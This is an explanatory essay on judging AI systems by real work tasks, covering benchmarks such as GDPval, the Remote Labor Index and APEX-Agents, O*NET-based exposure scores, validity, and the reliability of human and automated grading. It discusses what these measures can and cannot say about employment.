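# Testing AI on real tasks, and what such tests can say about jobs and society

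## What does it mean to judge AI by the tasks it can do?

Task-based evaluation means judging an AI system by giving it a defined piece of work and checking the result. The work may be a legal memo, a spreadsheet, a repair to a computer program or a translation. A professional in the field, a grader with a list of criteria or another computer program may check it. *ShellBench* (2026), a paper on AI agents (systems that use software tools over many steps), describes several such tests. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company and scores 175 tasks inside it. In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with that of professionals from 44 occupations and choose which they prefer, without knowing which is which. APEX-Agents has 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks, which a language model grades against written criteria.

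Many people look to the results of these tests for signs of whether firms will need fewer staff, the economy will produce more, or the public will be safer. The tests don't measure any of these outcomes. Drawing a conclusion about employment from a graded piece of work takes several inferences, and each one needs an assumption that has to come from outside the test.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

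A task is a single activity that a worker carries out, such as checking a technical term. In *Position*, a paper on forecasting AI's effects on labour, Lee (2026) treats tasks as the smallest units of work and builds up from them to workflows, teams, firms and economies. A job is a bundle of tasks. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) says an occupation combines jobs whose mixes of tasks differ. For example, one translator may spend the week on patents and another on film subtitles.

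Researchers who want a list of what an occupation involves usually turn to O*NET, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements. The department gathers the data by surveying workers in each occupation, and sometimes consults occupation experts as well. AI researchers have also begun to use O*NET to label tests. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matches individual test items to O*NET's categories to see which parts of working life the tests cover.

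O*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators* page lists 17 tasks. They include reading a document and rewriting it in another language, compiling terminology, keeping terms consistent through successive revisions, checking with authors what they meant, protecting confidential information, training other translators, agreeing fees with clients, and travelling with tourists. The entry covers both literary translators and court interpreters, so few people are likely to do all 17 tasks in a given year, and the list only loosely describes any one person's job.

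### How a task test differs from an exam

Many tests of language models resemble school exams. A standard test in this field is called a benchmark. It has a fixed set of items and a scoring rule, which let people compare systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, separate a benchmark into the phenomenon its designers care about, the task that stands in for it, and the metric. In the well-known benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning over several steps, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Fewer than a tenth of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, drawn from leading conferences up to 2024, used complete real-world tasks. Exam-style questions and invented situations were far more common.

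*SQBench* (2026) describes task-based evaluation as a move from judging an answer to judging a deliverable, a finished product that someone can check against a specification. In an exam-style translation test, a system might pick the best of four translations of a sentence, while in a task-based test it might receive a twelve-page supply contract, the client's glossary and last year's contract with the same supplier, and have to produce the finished file. It would then have to notice that the glossary and the old contract translate a term differently, choose between them, and keep the clause numbers intact. A system could do very well on the exam and still produce a file that no agency would send out.

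Realistic tasks are harder to grade than multiple-choice questions, because work such as a translated contract has no answer key. Two experienced translators may disagree about whether the translation is good enough. Tests also vary in how realistic they are, and even one that uses genuine documents usually leaves out the phone call in which the client explains what an odd clause was for.

### What a test measures, and where its result holds

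Shadish, Cook and Campbell, in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (2002), define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. They apply the term to conclusions, never to methods alone, so even a randomised experiment can lead to an invalid conclusion. Their opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to unintended cues from the researchers about when to start and stop, so the inference that it could do arithmetic was false even when its answers were correct.

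Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Competence in translation is one example. If the graders in a translation test read only the English version, a fluent translation of a contract will score well even if it reverses the liability clause. The choice of test items can also weaken validity. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict success with larger numbers.

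External validity concerns whether a result holds for people, tasks, settings and systems other than those studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the older framework to AI and covers four dimensions: persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Suppose a trial found that translators worked faster with an AI system. The persons studied might have been students, while the question is about specialists with twenty years in patent law. The setting might have been a quiet hour with no client waiting. The treatment was one version of one system, with a particular interface and instructions, and an agency may buy something else. The outcome was speed, which doesn't show how many errors clients later found or what the translators earned.

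That scheme comes from experiments on people. When an AI system works alone, there are no assisted workers to vary, so the question becomes whether the result would hold for other pieces of work, such as other contracts or poems. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, use the broader term "units", which covers both workers and pieces of work, and add time and causal mechanisms to the list. Time matters here because developers replace AI systems within months. *External Validity* also distinguishes between two kinds of extrapolation that people often confuse. One goes from a sample to the population it came from, say from 100 of an agency's contracts to all of them. The other goes to a different population, such as hospital leaflets, and is generally harder to defend because no leaflet had any chance of being in the sample.

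A frequent cause of failure in either case is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks studied differ systematically from those of interest. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of early adopters, who tend to be more skilled or more motivated than people who do not use AI, so a simple comparison of the two groups overstates the software's effect. Test items can have the same problem because designers can use only documents whose owners will release them, which are unlikely to include a merger agreement under negotiation.

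### From a test item to a society

Suppose an AI system has produced acceptable drafts in a translation test, and someone wants to know what will happen to translators.

The shortest step is from the items in the test to that kind of task in general. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain. Suppose graders accept 80 of 100 drafts. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.04, which gives a 95% range of roughly 72% to 88% for the wider set. That calculation assumes that the 100 texts are like a random draw from the wider set. If the designers chose short, clean texts because they were easy to find, the true figure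 for ordinary work could lie well outside the range, and no formula would reveal it. The step also assumes that the graders and a paying client mean the same thing by "acceptable".

Results on tasks support a conclusion about a job only if the tested tasks make up most of the job and can be separated from the rest of it. A system able to do 15 of the 17 tasks listed for a translator would not be doing 15/17 of the job, because the tasks take unequal amounts of time and some depend on others. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent economic theory on this point. AI can take over one task and leave a narrower human job when the tasks are only weakly connected, but the job may stay whole when they strongly support one another. Translation could fit either case. Drafting looks separable, but a translator often learns what to ask the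 author by struggling through the draft, and someone who receives a fluent text may not see that there was anything to ask. Lee warns that adding up task ratings into a risk for an occupation produces systematic errors, predicting too much displacement for some jobs and too little reorganisation for others. The warning applies equally to exposure scores, which are judgements of how far AI could help with an occupation's tasks, made without running a system.

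Even if an AI system can do a job, it changes the output of a worker or firm only if they decide to use it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out the standard economic model, in which a firm compares the cost of doing each task with labour and with machines and picks the cheaper. For a translation agency, the cost of using the system includes paying the reviser who checks the draft. In the survey behind the occupation's entry, 51% of respondents rated the consequences of an error as extremely serious, so many agencies will want to keep that reviser. Clients may also forbid the agency to send their documents to an outside system. And if finished translations already wait three days for a client's lawyer to approve them, faster drafting will not deliver them sooner. Predicting a change in output from what a system can do therefore assumes that people adopt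 the system, that checking costs less than drafting did, and that the rest of the process can make use of the time saved.

We cannot find the effect of AI on a labour market simply by adding up its effects on individual firms. Suppose every translator can now deliver twice as many words. If clients order the same volume as before, the trade needs half as many translators. If lower prices lead clients to double their orders, it needs the same number, and if they triple their orders, it needs 50% more. The technology is the same in all three cases, so the number of translators needed depends on how clients respond to price. A test of drafting cannot measure that response, and neither can a trial inside one agency, because a single agency is too small to move prices and wages across the trade. Economists use the term "general equilibrium effects" for the changes that appear once prices, wages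 and other people's behaviour have adjusted. Workers may also move into tasks that did not exist before, or into other occupations, so a count of translators alone would misstate what had happened to them.

The last step, to society over time, involves outcomes that employment figures don't measure. Cheap translation might let a patient read a discharge letter in her own language, but it might also introduce a dosage error that goes unchecked. If agencies stop giving simple texts to beginners, there may be fewer experienced revisers to catch such errors in fifteen years. Forecasting this far ahead requires assumptions about how institutions, training and the systems themselves will change. Lee notes that time savings on tasks can appear quickly, while redesigning organisations and retraining workers take much longer, so early and late measurements can differ and both be correct.

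Test results can understate AI's effect on jobs as well as overstate it. A system that tests poorly may still have a larger effect than its result suggests if an agency gives it better tools than the testers did, or if clients are content with a rough draft at a fraction of the price.

### Capability, use and effect

The claim that the translation system can do a task needs different evidence from the claim that people use it for that task. The first is about capability, and a well-made test can support it. The second is about behaviour and needs surveys, records of use or observation at work. Lee calls this realised use and points out that it can differ from capability, because cost, habit, rules and missing data can all keep people from using a system for work it can do. People may also use a system for work it does badly, especially where they cannot judge the result, as with a language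 they do not read.

The claim that AI changes employment is causal, and Chin and colleagues state plainly that technical capability does not settle it. According to O*NET OnLine, 75,300 interpreters and translators were employed in the United States in 2024. To say that AI raised or lowered a later figure, one would need to estimate what it would have been without AI, after allowing for changes in trade, migration and public budgets. Even if a change in employment closely matches the spread of AI, either could have caused the other. For example, agencies that cannot find enough translators have a strong reason to buy translation software. Their records would show staff shrinking as AI use grew, although the shortage came first.

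## Why run a test instead of estimating what AI could do?

Exposure scores are the main alternative to running a test. People or a language model produce them by reading a description of each task in an occupation and judging whether AI would help. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on such methods.

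### Rating every task in the US economy

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) produced the best-known scores. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET's 19,265 task statements and its 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader descriptions that tasks in several occupations can share. Under their rubric, raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with access to OpenAI's most powerful language model, and decide whether the model would cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality meant that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

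A task was labeled E1 if the model alone would save that much time, and E2 if the saving would also need software that someone could build around the model, such as a search tool for a company's own documents. Tasks that needed image capabilities were labeled E3, which the analysis counts with E2. All other tasks were labeled E0.

The authors labelled the plainly physical activities themselves. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the other activities and some of the tasks. An early version of GPT-4 then rated every task, using a rubric that the authors had reworded slightly to bring the model's labels closer to the human ones.

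Eloundou and colleagues scored each occupation by adding the share of its tasks rated E1 to half the share rated E2. Translators scored 82.4%, near the top. The human raters put 76.5% of translators' tasks in E1, more than for any other occupation. With 17 equally weighted tasks, those figures match 13 tasks rated E1 and two rated E2, since (13 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 17 is 82.4%.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. They did not forecast when anyone would adopt the technology, and their measure doesn't separate helping a worker from replacing one. It also depends heavily on software that did not yet exist. In the human ratings, 3% of workers had over half their tasks exposed to the model alone, and up to 49% had half or more exposed when complementary software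 and other generative models were counted in full. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* that *Science* published in 2024 gives the corresponding shares of jobs as 1.8% and just over 46%.

These are judgements from 2023 about a model that could take in roughly 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. Researchers still use them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models. Other researchers have replaced the rubric. Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly downloadable models rate 18,796 tasks on the assumption that the worker has an AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates whether AI could eventually learn each task through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts.

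### What a rater has to guess

A task statement is usually one sentence long. Someone rating "translate documents" has to imagine a typical document, and won't think of a contract whose glossary contradicts last year's version. The human raters in 2023 also mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and an online merchant who emails confirmations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that good labels would need people who do the work or know it in depth.

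They also called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and said they chose it because it was easy for annotators to interpret. The threshold can distort comparisons between occupations. If AI cuts the time every task in a job takes by 45%, the job scores zero, even though the worker saves 45% of the week. If another job has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest, that job scores 0.5, though the worker saves only 25% of the week.

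Estimates of exposure depend heavily on the half weight given to E2. Mouchel and colleagues counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings. The total was 5.5 million with no weight on unbuilt software, 36.2 million with the usual half weight, and 74.1 million with full weight. They regard the choice of weight as a value judgement that no data can settle. That seems right for a measure of exposure today, though we will learn over time which of the software gets built.

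Raters also disagree. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1. But each side gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by labeling at random at that rate. The correlation between their labels was just 0.22. They agreed much more closely on the overall scores for occupations.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine language models rate the same tasks using the same rubric, with a threshold of 25%. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model did the rating. The models ranked tasks and jobs much more similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Exposure scores are therefore more reliable for ranking jobs by exposure than for estimating how many jobs are exposed.

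Scores also go out of date. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the 2023 ratings rely on an early-2023 model, an American list of occupations and a view of work as separate tasks, and argues that these limits compound as people apply the scores elsewhere. Newer ratings are not all higher. Mouchel and colleagues adjusted one version of their index to match observed use of Anthropic's Claude models. In that version, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. These differences do not measure progress in AI, because the rubric, the raters and the adjustment all changed too.

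### Comparing ratings with use

One way to check the ratings is to see whether people use AI for the tasks that raters marked as exposed. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) did this by matching conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. Tasks rated E1 in 2023 make up 13.5% of the list but accounted for 68% of the observed use, while tasks rated E0 accounted for only 3%, so the ratings clearly contain some information.

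The ratings are much worse at predicting which of the exposed tasks people will bring to Claude. In computing and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings put 94% of tasks within reach of language models, while Anthropic's measure of actual coverage was 33%. Mouchel and colleagues took only the tasks that the 2023 ratings call feasible and compared those with recorded Claude use against those without. When a used task was paired with an unused one, the 2023 ratings ranked the used task higher about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. The newer ratings did so 64% to 67% of the time. These results are compatible with the 68% figure if a small number of E1 tasks, such as programming, account for a large part of the recorded use.

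Usage data is an imperfect check on the ratings. Claude is one of several AI products, and a lawyer may do the same task with specialist software whose use Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic's coverage measure also counts a task only if the 2023 raters judged it feasible, so it cannot reveal tasks they wrongly judged infeasible.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) uses a method between a rating and a test. A language model plays a worker, breaks a task into steps and estimates the time for each. It then reads a real chatbot response to a prompt for that task and estimates how much time the response would save. For a restaurant host taking reservations, an ordinary rubric gave a saving of 80–100%. The simulation gave 0–25%, partly because a chatbot with no link to the restaurant's systems cannot update the waiting list or call people back. Under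 the rubric, 68.7% of occupations had at least half their tasks moderately or highly exposed, compared with 46.6% under the simulation. The lower figure is probably closer to what a chatbot alone could do, but a model still made up the worker and the time estimates. Claude was used little or not at all for 79.4% of the tasks where the simulation predicted a worthwhile saving.

### Predicting success from measured abilities

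Another approach is to measure a system's general abilities and use them to predict which tasks it should manage. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to predicting a high jumper's results. An athlete's 85% success rate is little help in predicting the next jump unless you know how high the bars were. If you know that the athlete reliably clears two metres and fails above that, you can predict the result at any height.

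They defined 18 abilities, including working memory and the ability to reason about what other people think, and six levels of demand for each. A language model labels existing benchmark questions with the levels they require, and a system's level for each ability is the point at which it starts to fail. This approach is attractive because a new model needs only a new profile of its levels, while the description of the job can stay the same. Experts are also likely to be better at describing their own work than at guessing what an unfamiliar AI system can do.

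For this to predict success on a contract translation, someone would have to label real contracts on the same scale. The list of abilities would also have to include everything that can make a translation fail, and the system would have to fail consistently on tasks above its measured level. Prunty and colleagues say that the labelling is rarely feasible, because for most jobs no suitable collection of real tasks exists and staff don't have time to label their own. They instead asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was to their work. But importance doesn't measure difficulty, since clear communication may be the most important ability in a job that never requires more than an ordinary level of it. The resulting scores therefore can't show whether a system is capable enough for the work, and Prunty and colleagues recommend using them to choose what to pilot.

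### Why tests still need ratings

The best argument for ratings is that they can cover more occupations than tests. GDPval covers under 5% of US occupations, and Wan and colleagues roughly estimate, with low to medium confidence, that producing its tasks cost more than $500,000. A language model can rate every task in O\*NET for far less. Raters can also estimate what systems that nobody has built could do, which no test can measure. A government planning training courses for the 2030s needs to know about those systems.

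Tests often depend on a prior judgement about what AI could do. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET but included only text-based ones that a language model could address. In the benchmarks that Wan and colleagues built from synthetic data, one language model writes the test prompts, and another rejects any that a real worker would not send or that lack the information needed for an answer. Screening sensibly excludes tasks that a chatbot cannot do, such as repairing a roof, but it also limits what the results show. For example, a 70% success rate would apply only to the tasks that passed the screening, not to all of an occupation's work. Any mistakes in the screening would also affect the result.

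A map of the whole economy also shows which tests are missing. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes into topics such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. Most employers could therefore learn nothing about their own work from rapid progress on those benchmarks. This is the main argument for economically grounded evaluation, which draws test items from a list of what people are paid to do. Each score then refers to an identifiable part of the economy. Such tests can be fairly cheap to create. Wan and colleagues spent less than $1,000 generating questions for 43 of GDPval's occupations, and models' scores on them had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with their GDPval scores. They concede that GDPval's tasks are better, because they require finished work and test the use of tools.

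### What running the system adds

A label of E1 records that AI could help with a task, but includes no examples of it failing. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on 480 questions drawn from regulators and professional bodies. GPT-5.4 got 60.3% right overall but none of those for actuaries, sheet metal workers, or fish and game wardens. On a question for vets, it chose the wrong limit for anaesthetic gas in the air during surgery on a large animal. There were only about four questions per occupation, so a score of zero is weak evidence about actuarial work in general, and the models could not look anything up. Still, an employer can read the wrong answers and decide how much they would matter.

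Running the system also lets researchers measure time and cost instead of guessing. Suppose a translator needs six hours for a contract and the system drafts it in two minutes. If checking and repairing the draft takes two hours, the time falls by about two thirds and the E1 label was right. If the reviser finds a reversed liability clause and then has to compare every line with the original, the work might take four hours. The saving is then about a third, and the label should have been E0. The agency pays for the system in both cases.

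Ratings of what AI could do are hard to prove wrong. For example, the 2023 scores mark authorising drug refills as fully exposed. Anthropic had not observed Claude doing this, but judged that the rating still seemed correct because a language model could in theory speed the task up. A test with a pass mark set in advance can show that someone who expected the AI to succeed was wrong.

Tests can also mislead if the grading is poor. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) ran four models on 263 text tasks and found that average scores rose from 53.2 on easy tasks to 61.0 on hard ones. They traced this to their scoring method, which rewarded the longer answers that hard tasks produced. They published the models' responses, so anyone who doubts the scores can regrade the answers.

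## How are tests built from real work, and who decides whether the result is good enough?

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) and APEX-Agents all test AI systems on the kind of work that clients and employers pay for. In February 2026 the best scores were 74%, 4% and 30%, respectively. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that the three benchmarks differ in where the tasks come from, how long they take a person, what files and tools the system gets, and who grades the result. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in scores, so none of the scores measures the share of work AI can do.

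### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each produce over 5% of US GDP, and in each one picked the mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. GPT-4o decided which tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on things they had produced at work.

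In one of these tasks, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must send a prospective client a quote. The system receives the client's request and an Excel sheet of prices, looks up the World Health Organization standards the quote must meet, and produces a new Excel file. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. The usual headline figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the AI's work at least as good as the human's.

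The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) from work that freelancers had already finished (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each old project. They added some projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240 in 23 categories of work. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. In one, the client supplies a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and asks for a clean plan with dimensions, furniture options, and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

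Freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each RLI project. The median was 11.5 hours; a minority of very long projects raise the average. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

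Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks in APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor. The tasks take an expert about two hours each. In one, the system has to work out whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. It receives a folder with details of the breach and articles on the GDPR, but also another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU. The system cannot search the web. About 90% of the answers are text, and a language model checks them against a list of facts that a correct answer should contain. No grader compares the answers with a person's work, so a score of 30% doesn't measure how the system compares with a lawyer who had the same two hours.

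Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder during review, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much less like ordinary work this made them. Benchmark designers have good reason to make tasks harder, since a test that every model passes cannot rank the models. But someone who wants to know how much of a junior lawyer's week AI could handle needs a test that keeps the easy tasks.

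In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval is wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET's list, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few places where the best models are worth their price. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most capable models, but it would be a bad choice for studying employment, because a field can employ millions of people without ever needing the most expensive model.

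### What the tests leave out

None of the three benchmarks includes physical work. Under GDPval's 60% rule, up to two fifths of a covered occupation's weighted tasks can be non-digital and therefore outside the test. Mazeika and colleagues also dropped work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that graders could not easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. RLI therefore leans heavily towards things people can look at or listen to.

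All three tests also consist of a single exchange, in which the system gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in its files. RLI excludes tutoring and project management for this reason, and GDPval excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, on extensive unwritten knowledge or on proprietary software. Leaving out conversation often makes the tests easier for the AI, because finding out what a client wants can be the hardest part of a project. But it can also lower the AI's results. One RLI client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The Center for AI Safety rejected the attempt by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as unprofessional, partly for its crudely rounded prongs. A real client might have pointed out the prongs and quickly received a better version.

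GDPval and RLI give the system unusually complete instructions, with the information it needs and little else. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, the model did worse. Brand and Burnham think RLI's tidy folders are fairly realistic, since a freelancer usually knows little about a client beyond the brief. An employee, by contrast, has to find the right file among hundreds, and APEX-Agents imitates this by including duplicates and unrelated, half-finished projects. Nobody has established how closely this artificial clutter resembles the files in a real office.

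Even APEX-Agents leaves out what an employee would know about the wider company. Someone who prices medical equipment, for example, may know that the firm is trying to win business from a particular hospital group, or that the finance director has banned discounts above 10%. The designers of all three benchmarks also removed confidential and personal details from the files, which may have made the files simpler.

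Some GDPval tasks are also out of date, a problem that will grow with time. Over half the tasks involve research on the live web, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are written from the perspective of an earlier date. For example, one asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though it were still to come. A model tested today can look up what happened, so its score could rise a little without any improvement in the model.

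### How the scores have changed

When OpenAI published GDPval in autumn 2025, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6% against experts on a subset of 220 tasks. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. If two equally good professionals also tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the time, for a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that level, so graders on the whole preferred its work to the experts'.

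RLI scores started much lower. The table shows the main results, with the number of accepted projects each percentage implies and the 95% range that follows from testing only 240 projects.

| Published | System | Automation rate | Implied projects out of 240 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2–7% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4–10% |
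| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports from that month, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explained that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Fable 5 passed 16.1% of those, and if it had failed all the missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The Center later reported a score of 15.8%, which is between the two.

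The latest score is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Fable 5.2 attempted all 240 projects, 41.3% means that graders accepted 99 of them. The standard error is the square root of 0.4125 × 0.5875 ÷ 240, or about 0.032. Going 1.96 standard errors either side gives roughly 35% to 48%. (This simple formula works badly near zero, so the ranges in the table use Wilson's formula, which gives the same answer for Fable 5.2.)

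The early results are the least reliable because so few projects were accepted. Six agents in the first round scored between 0.8% and 2.5%, or between two and six accepted projects out of 240. Their ranking could easily have changed with another 240 projects. The rise from Manus to Fable 5.2 is far too large to be due to this kind of chance.

Like the earlier range for translation drafts, the 35–48% range applies only to work chosen in the same way as the sample. The 240 projects are not a random sample of remote work, or even of work on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories before they began, and the final set includes projects from only 23. They could also use only projects whose creators still had the files, had the right to sell them, and were willing to sell them for about $41.

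Mazeika and colleagues showed that RLI's projects match a random sample of Upwork jobs in how long they take. This is helpful, but we can infer little from it about how hard the projects are for AI, especially since success on RLI does not tend to fall as projects get longer. Fable 5.2's success rate across all remote work could be above 48%, since RLI has little of the writing and programming that AI does well. It could also be below 35%, since RLI leaves out all work that needs a conversation. A larger sample of the same kind would narrow the range but would not show whether the rate across all remote work is above or below it.

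The automation rate also counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. Mazeika and colleagues therefore report how much money each agent would have earned. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned only 1.2% of the money ($1,720 of $143,991), because the ones it completed were mostly cheap.

### How people grade the work

GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison. OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Averaging their grades was necessary because any two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not have been fully blind, because graders could identify a model by its style. Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

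Experts may also prefer work for reasons that matter little to a client. In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1, which came first overall, stood out for the look of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. For the medical equipment manufacturer, a well-laid-out price quote with a wrong total is worse than no quote, and the win-or-tie rate doesn't measure how often graders missed such errors.

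RLI's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, with a limit of 20, and three of them voted on each result. That is little time to inspect work that typically took a freelancer a day or more. In the first round it was probably enough, because the failures were obvious. Of the AI's deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. A wall drawn ten centimetres out of place would matter to a builder but be much harder to spot in 11 minutes.

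Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a deliverable. This doesn't show that their grading is more reliable than GDPval's, where agreement was 71%, because almost any two graders will agree if nearly everything fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The 94.4% is therefore weak evidence that evaluators can agree on work that is nearly good enough, and a system that scores 41% probably produces plenty of such work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

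Graders on the two benchmarks also answer different questions. GDPval's graders say which piece of work they prefer, so a model can lose with usable work, or win because the human expert's work was unusually poor. RLI's evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work, which is closer to what an employer wants to know, but they still use one freelancer's version as the standard. A second freelancer given the same brief would surely fall short of the first on some projects. The right comparison for Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore that second freelancer's score, which might be well below 100%.

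One alternative is to list in advance what a good result must contain. In UpBench, another benchmark based on Upwork jobs, freelancers break each job into criteria and grade the AI's work on each one. Mazeika and colleagues tried separate criteria for each RLI project but dropped them because a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish. Criteria work much better for the GDPR question in APEX-Agents, because a lawyer can list the facts that decide it.

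### How well machines grade the work

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers keep trying to automate it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI that opens both sets of files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge's overall acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted more than twice as many projects as humans had. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects (about 43), while humans had accepted 6.25% (15). For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and humans 8.33%.

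The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It could therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a system, but an architect's office could not rely on it to decide how many plans to send out unchecked.

The floor plan project shows one way an AI judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A grader has to open the model in the right software to discover this, and the Center says that operating such software is what current agents do worst. A threshold that works when bad submissions contain empty files and childlike drawings may also be too lenient once the bad submissions look professional.

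OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The agreement rate doesn't show which way the grader's errors go. Errors that fall evenly in both directions largely cancel out over 220 tasks, but if nearly all of them favour the AI, the final score will be much too high, as happened with RLI. Patwardhan and colleagues do not regard their grader as a full substitute for experts.

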